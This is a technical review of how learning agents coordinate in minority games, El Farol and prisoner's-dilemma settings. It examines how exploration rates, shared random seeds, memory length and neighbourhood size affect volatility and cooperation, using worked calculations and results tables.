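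Agents given exact figures also did no better than the best result for agents given only the winning sides. The advantage of exact figures is that agents don't need a longer memory in a larger group.

Sasidevan also varied how agents chose between tables with equal scores. With a one-day memory, agents that kept their current table often coordinated better than agents that chose at random. In groups of up to about 250 such agents, attendance followed a regular cycle with little waste.

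### Agents that allow for their own effect

Part of the crowding comes from a mistake in how agents score their tables. Suppose 51 agents choose A and 50 choose B, so B wins. An agent that chose A gives a point to its other table, which listed B. But if it had used that table, B would have had 51 agents and lost. Unused tables therefore get inflated scores, and the agent keeps switching to tables that perform worse than expected.

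The agent ignores the effect of its own choice on the total, known in markets as its market impact. *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* (Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, 1999) corrects for this by giving a bonus η to whichever table an agent has just used. In this version of the game, an agent wins or loses an amount proportional to the gap between the two sides. A bonus of η = 1 then offsets the agent's own effect on average, while η = 0 gives the usual game.

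The correction matters even though one agent among thousands barely changes attendance, because every agent makes the same error in the same direction. In the crowded regime, theory predicts that volatility falls suddenly as soon as η is above zero, and simulations with 101 agents and eight possible records also showed a large drop. At η = 1, each agent settles on a single table and the group reaches a Nash equilibrium. Each agent also has its own reason to make the correction, because its average payoff rises or stays the same as its own η increases from 0 to 1.

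The correction also reverses the effect of giving agents more tables. Without it, the critical value rises with the number of tables per agent, S, and is roughly S/2 − 0.66, or 0.34 for two tables, 0.84 for three and 1.34 for four. Extra tables can therefore push a well-coordinated group into the crowded regime, even though any one agent would benefit from having more. With the correction, extra tables lower volatility.

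True history helps the agents in this version. Once every agent has settled on one table, the same record always leads to the same winner, and the game repeats a fixed cycle of records. The cycle's length grows with the square root of the number of possible records. With m = 10, the cycle would contain about 32 of the 1,024 records, which lowers the effective α for 101 agents from 10 to about 0.3. The agents then have to coordinate on far fewer records, and volatility becomes very small. Invented records drawn at random never settle into a cycle, so they don't provide this benefit. Cavagna's result therefore depends on agents that misjudge their own effect.

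### What depends on fixed tables

The α curve describes agents that use strategy tables. Chakraborti and colleagues report that the transition persists under many changes to the tables, with added noise in the agents' decisions, and when only a fixed share of the agents follows the original rules. But α is calculated from the number of rows in a table, so it has no obvious equivalent for learners without tables.

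Kets defends random tables as a way to avoid guessing which rules people use. In a minority game, almost any rule can be sensible if enough others follow the opposite one. Agents that can never revise a bad entry are harder to justify. Challet and Zhang periodically replaced the worst player with a copy of the best one, sometimes giving the copy one new table. Waste fell over time and then levelled off. When they allowed only exact copies, the players became nearly identical and waste was enormous. So new tables can reduce crowding, but only if the agents stay different enough.

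Some simple rules avoid crowding without any tables. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, N agents can reach the best possible split if winners stay where they are and losers switch with a small probability p. If p is around 1/N, they reach it in a number of rounds proportional to log N. The agents need no record beyond their own last result, but they must know roughly what N is.

Knowing the exact attendance makes the process faster. If the gap between the two sides is g, each agent on the larger, losing side switches with probability (g − 1)/(N + g). Suppose 60 of 101 agents are on A and 41 are on B. The gap is 19, so each agent on A switches with probability 18/120, or 0.15. On average nine of them move, which leaves 51 on A and 50 on B. The number of rounds needed grows only as log log N. The public attendance figure confuses agents with random tables, but it is very useful to agents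 that have a rule for responding to it and use chance to avoid all moving at once. However, Sasidevan points out that once the agents reach the best split, the 51 on the losing side stay there.

Q-learners can also reach this split without seeing any public history, so the failures of table-holding agents do not automatically apply to them. Crowding requires only that agents respond alike to the same cue, as language-model agents might. It may also affect people. Kets cites experiments by Erev and Rapoport in which people decided whether to enter a market of limited size. Telling them what the other players had done could lower their average earnings.

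## How much exploration coordination needs

Defenders of independent learning blame many of its failures on badly set exploration, while critics blame local feedback itself. Earlier results partly support both explanations. In experiments by Matignon and colleagues, plain Q-learners with a carefully chosen exploration schedule found the best outcome every time in one game, but groups of four or five mostly failed once the rewards became noisy. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to change only how much the agents explore and keep their information fixed.

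### 101 Q-learners at different temperatures

Zheng and colleagues measured volatility in the minority game at different temperatures. Each of their 101 agents sees how many agents chose the first option in the last round, so its Q-table has 102 rows and two columns. All estimates start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.9, and a win gives a reward of 1. Agents choose actions by the softmax rule. Their updates use the average estimate in the next state, weighted by the probability of each action, instead of the maximum. For each temperature, Zheng and colleagues let the agents play 50,000 rounds, then measured volatility over another 5,000 and averaged it over 100 runs.

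| Temperature | What happens | Volatility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | Most runs get stuck in repeating cycles | About 0.25 |
| Up to 0.012 | More and more runs reach a 50–51 split | Falls towards 0.0025 |
| 0.012 to 0.24 | Every run reaches a 50–51 split | 0.0025 |
| 0.24 to about 5 | The split breaks down or never forms | Rises above 0.25, then falls back |
| Above 5 | Agents choose almost at random | About 0.25 |

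Agents reach the ideal split fastest at a temperature of about 0.034, but a wide range of temperatures works, the highest being 20 times the lowest. This range hardly changed when Zheng and colleagues increased the group to 1,001 agents. They got similar results with other capacities and with an even number of agents.

The thresholds depend on the size of the reward and on the other learning settings. If the reward for a win were 10 instead of 1, every estimate would be ten times larger, and so would every threshold. At a temperature of 0.1, which works well in the main experiment, agents with a high learning rate and a low discount factor did worse than coin flips.

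### Why cycles form and break

At a temperature near zero, one win is enough to fix an agent's behaviour. Suppose attendance was 48 last round, and an agent goes and wins. Its estimate for going after 48 rises from 0 to 0.1, while its estimate for staying home remains 0. At a temperature of 0.00001, going is then e^10,000 times as likely as staying home, so the agent will go whenever the previous round's attendance was 48.

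Once all the agents have firm preferences, each attendance figure determines the next. There are only 102 possible figures, so one must eventually recur, and attendance then cycles. Zheng and colleagues show one cycle that lasts six rounds, with attendance often far from 50 or 51.

A cycle lasts only if every agent wins at least once in it. If an agent never wins, its estimates shrink towards zero, by at most 10% per update. An estimate that starts at 0.1 needs at least 87 updates to fall to 0.00001, where the temperature is high enough for the agent to start choosing at random. Its new choices change the attendance, which puts other agents in unfamiliar situations, and the cycle collapses. The group then wanders until it falls into another cycle. A lasting cycle must have at least three rounds, because at most 50 agents win per round, so two rounds give at most 100 wins for 101 agents.

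About 30% of runs at near-zero temperature still reach the 50–51 split. Since volatility averages about 0.25 across all runs, the other runs must average about 0.36, which is clearly worse than coin flips.

Exploration helps because agents in a poor cycle sometimes switch away from their preferred actions before their estimates have decayed. As the temperature rises from zero to 0.012, long cycles become rarer, and the share of runs that reach the ideal split rises from about 30% to nearly 100%. Zheng and colleagues compare the cycles to shallow valleys in a landscape. A small shake gets a ball out of a shallow valley but not out of the deepest one.

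### How the agents sort themselves

In the ideal split, 50 agents always go, 50 always stay home, and one switches at random. The side this agent joins has 51 members and loses, so the agent never wins. Its estimates for both choices stay near zero, so it keeps switching. Its choice decides which side wins, and the other 100 agents each win about half the time.

Which agent ends up in the losing role is a matter of chance. In one run, agent 39 was the permanent loser after an attendance of 50, and agent 71 after an attendance of 51. Each had a fixed preference in the situation where the other was the loser, so one agent's choice affected whether the other won. Agent 39 happened to win more often and developed a firm preference in both situations, which left agent 71 as the loser in both.

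The arrangement survives occasional mistakes. If an agent accidentally stays home when it otherwise always goes, the switching agent has a 50% chance of winning that round. If it wins, it slightly prefers the winning action afterward, but that preference fades as it goes back to losing.

A rough calculation shows why the roles fail at higher temperatures. A settled agent wins half its rounds, so its usual action is worth about 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If it switches sides for one round, it is certain to lose, because its new side has at least 51 members, so switching is worth at most 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. With accurate estimates, the gap would be about 0.5, and agents would depart from their roles in up to 0.7% of rounds at a temperature of 0.1, 11% at 0.24 and 27% at 0.5. In practice, the estimate for the unused action often lags, so departures can be rarer. Just above the threshold, at 0.26, Zheng and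 colleagues saw the ideal split form after about 1,000 rounds and later break down, as one agent's departures deprived others of rewards and weakened their preferences too.

More exploration than this makes the group worse than random over a range of temperatures, but for a different reason than the crowding among agents with strategy tables. At a temperature of 0.5, some agents still have strong preferences, while many others choose almost at random. The number who strongly prefer going seldom equals the number who strongly prefer staying, and the imbalance lasts because these agents take about 100 times as long to switch as the undecided ones. Suppose 25 agents always go, 16 always stay and 60 flip coins. The coin flips alone give a variance of 15. Average attendance is 55 instead of 50.5, which adds 4.5², or 20.25. Volatility is then 35.25/101, or about 0.35. At a temperature of 10, no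 agent has a strong preference, so the imbalance disappears and volatility returns to 0.25, the level for random choice.

### What the result says about local feedback

The experiment is clear evidence that the amount of exploration can decide whether the agents coordinate. They had the same information at every temperature, but their volatility ranged from a hundredth of the random baseline to above it. A researcher who had tried only a temperature of 0.001, or only 0.5, would have concluded that Q-learners cannot coordinate in this game.

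The agents see last round's attendance, a public total, and learn separate preferences for each attendance figure, so the result does not show that local feedback is enough. In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues attribute the large fluctuations in earlier minority-game experiments to agents that considered only their own actions.

Some evidence suggests that agents can sort themselves without public totals. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Whitehead that learners in the El Farol game divide into those who always go and those who never do. His agents used a rule by Erev and Roth that needs only the agent's own rewards and makes an action more likely in proportion to the payoffs it has brought. But the proof concerns the agents' eventual behavior, and a group that takes very long to reach it could waste much of the resource in the meantime.

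### Small individual rates in a large group

If each of the 101 agents explores by departing from its preferred action in 1% of rounds, at least one of them does so in about 64% of rounds (1 − 0.99^101). To keep rounds with any exploration to 1%, each agent would have to explore in only about one round in 10,000, and would learn about its alternatives very slowly.

How much this matters depends on the game. In the minority game, one departure changes attendance by one. With 50 agents supposed to go, 50 supposed to stay and one switching at random, the variance of attendance is 0.99 + 0.25 = 1.24 if each of the 100 settled agents departs from its role 1% of the time. The volatility is then about 0.012, five times the ideal but a twentieth of the random baseline. In the climbing game, one agent's departure can turn a reward of 11 into a penalty of 30 for both agents.

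The exploration rule also matters. Under the softmax rule, the settled agents in the minority game explore less on their own as the gaps between their estimates grow, while the permanent loser keeps exploring. This suits a splitting task because only the agent without a place needs to look for one.

### Coordination without fixed roles

Agents can also coordinate well without dividing permanently into goers and stayers. Rao, Han and Xu reported this in 2025 for agents that directly adjust their probabilities of acting, without estimating what an action is worth. *Network Analysis on the Symmetric Coordination in a Reinforcement-Learning-Based Minority Game* (2025) examines the same kind of coordination among 201 agents.

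These agents see the last five winning sides, which gives 32 possible situations, and they keep a preference for each side in each situation. After an episode of several rounds, an agent adds up its rewards and strengthens the preferences for the choices it made in proportion to the total. A softmax rule turns preferences into probabilities. Volatility was far below 0.25 at temperatures from 0.00001 to 0.005. These temperatures are all lower than those that worked for the Q-learners, but the two scales are not comparable because a preference is not an estimate of reward.

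Over the last 2,000 rounds of training, no agent had an obvious fixed role. Attendance stayed steady because the agents' choices were slightly negatively correlated. If each agent goes half the time and the average correlation between two agents is c, volatility is 0.25 × (1 + 200c). An average correlation of only −0.004 is enough to reduce volatility from 0.25 to 0.05.

The study counts two agents as linked if their correlation is above 0.3 or below -0.3. Of the 20,100 pairs, 699 were linked because they tended to agree and 804 because they tended to differ. The agreeing pairs formed 214 triangles, while the differing pairs formed one. This is expected, because if agent A usually differs from agent B, and B usually differs from agent C, then A and C tend to agree.

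The agents are probably less random than they look. Given their histories and preferences, they draw their choices independently. If every agent took its preferred side with probability 0.9, these draws alone would give a volatility of 0.09. Volatility well below that would require most agents to choose one side with near certainty in any given round. They may therefore have roles that depend on the last five winners and change from round to round. The study also reports that the two sides remained balanced throughout training, but 50 permanent goers and 50 permanent stayers would be just as balanced, so balance does not rule out fixed roles.

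If the pattern holds up, it has a practical advantage over the Q-learners' split, because no agent has to lose forever. But it emerged more slowly, with the network of correlations settling after roughly 50,000 to 75,000 rounds. In one run at a temperature of 0.1, Zheng's agents reached the ideal split in about 260 rounds. Both groups of agents relied on public history, so neither result shows whether agents could coordinate using only their own rewards.

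### The critical exploration rate

In matching tasks, more exploration can also reduce the number of stable outcomes to one. When there are several, the agents' starting points can decide which one they reach. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much exploration is needed to leave a single stable outcome in games with many actions and randomly drawn payoffs.

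They describe each game by the number of players, p, and the correlation between any two players' payoffs, c. With c = 1 all players receive identical payoffs, and with c = 0 their payoffs are unrelated. For large p, their results suggest that the critical exploration rate is

T_crit = (1 + c) · √(e(p − 1)),

where e is about 2.718. With ten players this gives about 4.9 for unrelated payoffs and 9.9 for identical ones. Identical payoffs therefore require about twice as much exploration as a many-player zero-sum game, in which c is close to zero. Chan and colleagues measure exploration relative to the typical difference in payoff between actions, so these figures cannot be compared directly with the temperatures in the minority game.

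Players need more exploration when their interests agree because they reinforce each other's choices, which makes many different conventions stable. In strongly competitive games, low exploration tends to produce chaotic behaviour. Simulations with two, three and five players, each run from 100 different starting points, broadly matched the theory, although it overestimated the critical exploration rate when players' payoffs were nearly unrelated.

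Exploring enough to guarantee a single stable outcome can lead to poor coordination. Suppose two softmax learners choose between A and B. Each earns 1 if they match and 0 if they differ, and each knows how often its partner chooses A. The critical temperature is 0.5. Above it, the only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, so they match half the time. At a temperature of 0.3, there are two stable outcomes, one where both mostly choose A and one where both mostly choose B, and the agents match 91% of the time in either.

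Now suppose matching on A gives a reward of 10 and matching on B gives a reward of 1. At temperatures below about 0.2, the agents can get stuck on B. Just above 0.2, they no longer get stuck there and end up choosing A almost every time. Exploration works well in this case because one convention is much better than the other. A designer who does not know the rewards cannot tell which case applies. Chan and colleagues leave the best exploration rate as an open question.

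These learners also have more information than independent learners do. At each step they update the value of every action, including those they did not take, using its exact average payoff against the others' current behaviour. An independent learner would have to estimate these averages from its own noisy rewards, and the critical rate does not account for that difficulty.

### Exploration and cooperation

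Two studies from January 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about how exploration affects cooperation. Geng, Chen and colleagues found in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* that exploration steadies learning and can help agents cooperate. Weng and Lee found in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that exploration makes cooperation collapse.

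The agents of Geng and colleagues use actor-critic learning, in which a critic estimates the value of each action and an actor gradually changes the probability of taking each one. The agents explore because they receive a bonus for keeping these probabilities even. Let z be the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two actions, and D the difference between their estimated values. If we leave out the learning rate, z changes at the rate D − ηz, where η is the strength of exploration.

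Without exploration, η is zero and z adds up every past difference in value, so an old advantage affects the agent indefinitely. Exploration adds the term −ηz, which makes old advantages fade, so the agent keeps a strong preference for an action only while it is still worth more. If one action is steadily worth 1 more than the other, z settles at 1/η. The agent then takes the better action 88% of the time when η is 0.5 and 58% of the time when η is 3.

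Geng and colleagues first tested this in matching pennies, where one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Their version has two states, with the players' roles reversed between them. Without exploration, the players' strategies kept circling, and the motion became chaotic when the players cared a lot about the future. With η at 0.1, strategies from ten different starting points all settled on choosing between the two sides at random with equal probability.

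The second game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player gets 4 when both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. But any defection moves the game to a degraded state where both get nothing, with a 5% chance of recovery each round. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever with a cooperator is worth 40, while defecting once is worth about 16. Defecting is still better against a partner who defects. The degraded state in effect turns the dilemma into a matching task, where mutual cooperation is the good outcome and mutual defection is the bad one.

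With weak exploration (η = 0.5), the players reached cooperation from only about half of all starting points. At η = 1.5, the outcome in which both mostly defect disappeared, and the players reached cooperation from every starting point where both actions had some chance of being played. At still higher values, exploration also weakened the preference for cooperating. Moderate exploration similarly removes the poor convention in the example with payoffs of 10 and 1.

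Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each played an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. The agents shared one deep Q-network, trained on their pooled experience. Each agent saw its own last action and its neighbours' last actions. The temperature fell during 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee then measured cooperation over another 5,000 steps, with the temperature at 0.1 and learning switched off.

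Cooperation fell steadily as the average temperature in the first half of training increased. The network remained stable, but its estimates for cooperating and defecting moved closer together until they were nearly equal. When the estimates differ by 0.02, for example, a softmax agent at a temperature of 0.1 takes the better action only 55% of the time.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

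| | Geng and colleagues | Weng and Lee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 2, each with its own policy | 900 with one network |
| Effect of defection | Degrades the environment for both | Affects payoffs and what neighbours see |
| Exploration | Constant bonus for even probabilities | Temperature that falls during training |
| Value estimates | Nearly accurate before behaviour changes | Learned while everyone's behaviour changes |

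The last difference matters a lot. In one simulation by Geng and colleagues, the critic's learning rate was 100,000 times the actor's. This gives the critic time to average out the other player's random actions, similar to how agents in the convergence proofs keep their policies nearly fixed for a phase while they update their estimates. Weng and Lee's network doesn't have this time. It trains on stored experiences of 900 agents whose behaviour has since changed, and the same view of four cooperating neighbours can mean stable cooperation at one stage and chance at another.

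Weng and Lee blame the shared network, but their tests only partly support this. They divided the agents into ten random groups of 90, each with its own network. At low exploration rates, cooperation still became more fragile as exploration increased, but at high rates it partly recovered. The grouped agents cooperated so much less overall that Weng and Lee had to set the threshold for cooperation at 15% for the grouped agents, compared with 55% for the fully shared network. Dividing the network made cooperation less sensitive to exploration but did not make agents more cooperative overall. Weng and Lee did not test 900 separate learners, which would be the natural comparison for independent learning.

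The more persuasive test kept the shared network but added information to its input. When the input included both the current temperature and how far training had progressed, cooperation no longer fell with more exploration and even rose slightly. Either signal alone helped only in some ranges. This suggests that much of the damage came from the network's inability to distinguish early, noisy behaviour from later behaviour.

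The game may explain another part. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an agent has a reason to cooperate only if its neighbours respond to what it does. Neighbours that explore more act more randomly and respond less, so the network may learn that cooperation brings no benefit. Geng's players have another reason to cooperate, because defection ruins the environment even if the partner never retaliates. Testing separate and shared networks in both games could measure how much each difference contributes.

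### Exploring together

Agents could avoid confusing each other if they all explored at the same time and in the same way. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) does this with a common random seed, a number from which each agent's software generates the same sequence of random choices. The agents agree on the seed before play and exchange nothing afterwards.

Kant-Q searches for the action that each agent would want everyone to take. After every round, an agent learns whether all the others chose the same action as it did, and it updates its estimate only if they did. When agents explore independently, such matches quickly become too rare as the number of agents grows. If each of N agents explores with probability ε and has m actions, the probability that they all try a particular action that none of them currently prefers is (ε/m)^N. With ε = 0.5 and eight actions, that is about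 one visit in a million for five agents, and it would practically never happen with 200. With a shared seed, the agents all try any given action together in one visit out of eight, however many agents there are.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lake that holds up to 20 tons of fish per agent. Each month, every agent asks for one of eight amounts between 0 and 50 tons, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If every agent takes 10 tons a month, a full lake refills each time, and each agent catches 120 tons in a year. After a million training steps, the agents stopped exploring and fished for 12 months. The table shows the average catch per agent in tons.

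| Learning method | Exploration in training | 5 agents | 200 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kant-Q | Shared | 120 | 120 |
| Kant-Q | Independent, ε = 0.5 | 50 | 20 |
| Q-learning from own catch | Independent, ε = 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Q-learning from average catch | Independent, ε = 0.5 | 2 | 48 |
| Q-learning from average catch | Independent, ε = 0.1 | 113 | 20 |

A catch of 20 tons means the agents emptied the lake in the first month. The last two rows show how hard it is to choose an exploration rate in advance. For five agents that learned from the group's average catch, reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the result from almost nothing to nearly the best possible, but for 200 agents the same change worsened the result.

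The comparison also bears on the dispute over local feedback. With a shared seed, all the agents match in every training round, so the signal about matching gives them no new information. An ordinary Q-learner that explored this way would learn from its own catch and make the same kind of updates as Kant-Q. The difference between the 120-ton and 20-ton results therefore comes mainly from the agents exploring together.

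Kant-Q agents succeed partly because they never learn how to exploit each other. During training, no agent takes 50 tons while the others take 10, so none discovers that doing this would increase its own reward. They could discover it if they later went back to exploring on their own. They also have no defence against an outsider that always defects, because they learn only from rounds in which everyone takes the same action.

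Agents with a shared seed do not communicate during play, and each keeps its own estimates, but they are not independent learners in the usual sense because someone planned their exploration jointly beforehand. In this respect they resemble the players in Bubeck and colleagues' work, who needed a public source of random numbers. The method suits fleets of identical agents from one developer far better than agents from different developers that happen to meet.

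A shared seed also doesn't help in a splitting task unless something else distinguishes the agents. Two identical radios with the same seed would pick the same channel every time and collide. Radios with different numbers could avoid this, but with enough channels they would not need the seed, as Gan's labelled players show.

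## How much of the past learning agents can use

Even with the right amount of exploration, agents may do better or worse depending on how much of the past they use. They can find patterns in a longer record that don't appear in a shorter one. But lengthening the record increases the number of possible records, and a Q-learner must learn separately how to act after each one while the other agents keep changing.

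### The cost of a longer record

If each Q-learner in a minority game sees the last m winning sides, its Q-table needs a row for each of the 2^m possible records. The next table shows the effect in a game of 10,000 rounds, assuming all records are equally common and the agent takes both actions equally often.

| m | Possible records | Visits to each | Updates per action | Rounds between updates |
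| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 313 | 156 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 5 | 2,048 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate's starting value still has 59% of the weight (0.9^5) after five updates. An agent with m = 10 therefore ends the game with estimates that reflect its starting values more than its experience.

Old experience also becomes outdated. At this learning rate, the last 20 updates make up 88% of an estimate. With m = 1 they cover about 80 rounds, but with m = 10 they would cover about 41,000, and the other agents may have changed their behaviour completely in that time. At a learning rate of 0.5, the last three updates make up the same share of an estimate. With m = 10 they still cover about 6,000 rounds, and an estimate based on so few results is very noisy.

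An agent that used its whole history would never be in the same state twice. Garrido-Merchán points out that any repeated game can be rewritten as a game whose state is everything that has happened so far. The rewritten game loses no information, but its number of states grows exponentially with time, so it is not a practical way to learn.

The number of possible states can exaggerate how long agents need to learn, because they may visit only a few of them. For example, the Q-learners of Zheng and colleagues use only two of their 102 rows once they reach the 50–51 split. If the agents used a record of winning sides instead, they would keep encountering every possible record, because one agent's random choices decide who wins in that split and make every string of past winners equally common. Past winners also don't help predict the next one, so a longer record would slow learning without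 giving the agents any useful information.

Designers can make learning easier by summarising the record. Zheng and colleagues, in their 2026 review, describe the choice of state as a dilemma because too much information makes learning far harder and too little can hide good strategies. They cite a model in which agents compare the numbers of cooperators and defectors around them without counting each exactly. Neural networks can also apply what they learn from one record to similar ones, so the calculation above applies most directly to learners that use tables.

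Long records are more useful when the other agents do not change. *Policy-focused Agent-based Modeling using RL Behavioral Models* (2020) trained a single learner in a minority game against agents with fixed rules. In one population, the winning side repeated the pattern 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Every run of three results occurs only once in this cycle, so three rounds of memory are enough to predict the next winner. But the learner played against several populations and could not always tell from three rounds which one it was facing, so it needed six rounds of memory to play perfectly against all of them.

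Evolutionary models give a similar result for strategies that agents do not have to learn. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), longer memory supports cooperation when games go on indefinitely, but it helps less in short games, which end before much history builds up. Among agents that do learn, the review by Zheng and colleagues describes a multi-agent system that discovered a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma based on the last two rounds, which beat most known strategies. Two players with two actions each can produce only 16 two-round histories, so a table for this strategy would still be small.

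### Learners that see only their own last action

If long records are hard to learn from, a very short one might work better. *Q learning in the minority game* (Andrecut, Ali and Ali, 2001) found that Q-learning suppressed crowding and brought agents close to the best equilibrium. *Reinforcement learning meets minority game* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2019), which first appeared in 2018 as *Artificial intelligence meets minority game*, tested a much larger group.

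Each of the 5,001 agents has only its last choice of side as its state, not whether it won, so its Q-table has two rows and two columns. Agents explore with probability 0.02, and both the learning rate and the discount factor are 0.9.

Some agents learn to stay on one side, while others learn to switch sides every round. The switchers mostly move together, so the crowded side alternates. Switchers in step with this pattern win every round, and agents that stay put win every other round. Zhang and colleagues derive formulas by which a switcher's estimate for switching settles at 10, while a stayer's estimate for staying moves between 4.76 and 5.24.

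The number of switchers falls even though switching brings higher rewards. A switcher that stays put once by accident then switches at different times from the others and arrives at the crowded side every time, so its estimate of the reward from switching drops. Zhang and colleagues calculate that about 1% of switchers become stayers each round, while about 0.13% of stayers become switchers. As the number of switchers falls, attendance swings less and approaches capacity.

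This continues until the same side wins twice in a row. Suppose 2,440 agents always choose A, 2,520 always choose B, and 41 switch together. Attendance at A is then 2,481 or 2,440, both below the capacity of 2,500.5, so A wins every round. The agents that stay on B keep losing, and many of them start switching. A large swing follows, and the process repeats. Random exploration can also cause two wins in a row once few switchers are left. Without exploration, the number of switchers stays constant and the swings never shrink.

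Zhang and colleagues conclude that Q-learning effectively eliminates herding, because the group keeps moving towards the best split. Zheng and colleagues consider the recurring swings too large for this to be a satisfactory solution. They suggest the swings might occur because agents ignore what others do, but they do not test this. Their own agents, which see last round's attendance, reach the best split, but the two experiments differ in several other ways.

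| | Zhang and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent sees | Its own last choice | Last round's attendance |
| Rows in the Q-table | 2 | 102 |
| Agents | 5,001 | 101, with checks up to 1,001 |
| Exploration | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.02 | Softmax, several temperatures |
| Learning rate | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value of the next state | Its highest estimate | Its average estimate |
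| Result | Shrinking swings with large bursts | Steady 50–51 split |

Exploration alone is too weak to produce the bursts. If nearly all 5,001 agents had fixed roles, split evenly between the two sides, and chose the other side 1% of the time, attendance would typically miss capacity by only about seven agents. The way the agents learn must amplify these small errors.

The learning rate could cause this even if the missing information had no effect. Each loss cuts a stayer's estimate by 9% at a learning rate of 0.9 but would cut it by only 1% at 0.1, so two losses in a row would be much less likely to make it switch at the lower rate. The results of Zheng and colleagues also suggest that the learning rate matters, since their agents reached the best split mainly when the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high.

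If missing information is the cause, the agents may need only a little more information. An agent that remembers its last choice and whether it won can work out which side won, because if it lost, the other side must have won. Adding the agent's last result to its state would therefore give it the most recent entry in the public record of winners, without directly showing it anything about the other agents.

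### How many neighbours to watch

An agent can also watch more of the other agents instead of looking further back. Ku, Ou and colleagues (August 2026) varied how many others each agent watches in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*. They placed 2,500 Q-learners on a 50 × 50 lattice, where each plays a prisoner's dilemma with k neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1.1 and the cooperator loses 0.1. A player's reward is its average payoff over its neighbours.

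The state is the number of neighbours that cooperated in the last round. A player with k neighbours therefore has k + 1 states, from 2 when k = 1 to 13 when k = 12. The learning rate is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.9, and players explore 1% of the time. Ku and colleagues ran the game for two million rounds and measured cooperation over the last 10,000.

Cooperation peaked when players had about three neighbours. In scale-free networks, where most players have few links and a few hubs have many, it peaked among players with four neighbours. Hubs almost never cooperated, whereas they usually sustain cooperation in models where players imitate successful neighbours.

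Ku and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between having enough information and being able to learn from it. With one neighbour, players almost always defected. With three, they typically cooperated for about six rounds and then defected for about 15, which suggests they cooperated in roughly three rounds out of ten. With 12, they kept switching and cooperated for only one round at a time, which Ku and colleagues take as a sign that learning was incomplete.

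A shortage of rounds cannot be the whole reason, because even with 13 states, two million rounds allow an average of more than 150,000 visits to each. But the visits were very uneven. States with four or more cooperating neighbours almost never occurred, so players had little chance to learn how to act where they were most inclined to cooperate. A higher learning rate increased cooperation in large neighbourhoods and reduced it in small ones, which also fits the idea that some states had too few visits.

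Changing k, the number of neighbours, changes the game as well as how many players each player sees. With 12 neighbours, a player that starts cooperating raises each neighbour's count by only one out of 12, so the neighbours have little reason to respond, and cooperation could decline even if everyone learned perfectly. The low result for k = 1 may also have another cause. Each player draws its neighbours at random from the nearest positions. If these draws are independent, a player's only neighbour has chosen it in return just a quarter of the time, so most players cannot reward or punish the player they are watching. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the number of opponents fixed and varying only how many of them each player sees.

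The study is about a social dilemma, so its results apply to resource sharing only by analogy. In the prisoner's dilemma, information helps players cooperate mainly by letting them respond to each other. In the minority game, an agent that moves to the less crowded side helps itself and usually the group as well. The state-count problem affects both games, but there is no reason to expect three or four to be the best number in both.

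### Tasks that need little memory

Some agents need only a short memory because their task is simple. In *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Khushiyant, 2025), agents search a grid for food and avoid hazards. They remember where they found food, danger and other agents, and they can leave traces in the environment for others to read. On a 15 × 15 grid, agents that could store ten memories averaged 1,659.63 on a combined score for exploration, food collection and coordination, and agents that could store 50 averaged 1,654.11.

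The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.91). But scores varied so much between the 50 runs of each version that the test could have missed a true difference of up to about 8% in either direction. Khushiyant suggests that ten entries are enough to cover a small grid and expects that larger grids may need more.

Agents with memory but no traces scored 1,564, compared with 927 for agents with neither and 1,117 for agents that moved at random. Memory improved the score by 69% over the rule without memory but by only 40% over random movement, so the rule without memory was a poor baseline. The experiment also does not test the main drawback of a longer record, which is that it creates more states in which agents must learn how to act. These agents follow fixed scoring rules instead of using Q-learning, so more memories only give them more places to consider.

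Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined whether standard test tasks for cooperating agents require history. An earlier paper, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), had found that many common ones do not. Tessera and colleagues trained agents in 37 scenarios, some with recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and some with networks that use only the current observation. They did ten training runs per version and used two algorithms, one in which each agent learns its own value estimates and one that uses a central estimate during training.

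A scenario counted as benefiting from memory if it passed two tests. First, the recurrent agents had to earn significantly more than the reactive ones. Second, the agents' past had to help predict their actions even after accounting for their current observations. The second test compared the agents' real action sequences with shuffled ones. All 37 scenarios passed the second test, but only 16 passed both.

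| Benchmark | Type of task | Scenarios that benefited from memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MPE | Simple movement and signalling | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, version 1 | Team combat | 9 of 9 |
| SMAX, version 2 | Team combat | 3 of 3 |
| MaBrax | Joint control of a robot body | 1 of 5 |
| Hanabi | Card game with hidden information | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked, version 1 | Cooking in a shared kitchen | 0 of 5 |
| Overcooked, version 2 | Cooking with hidden information | 0 of 11 |

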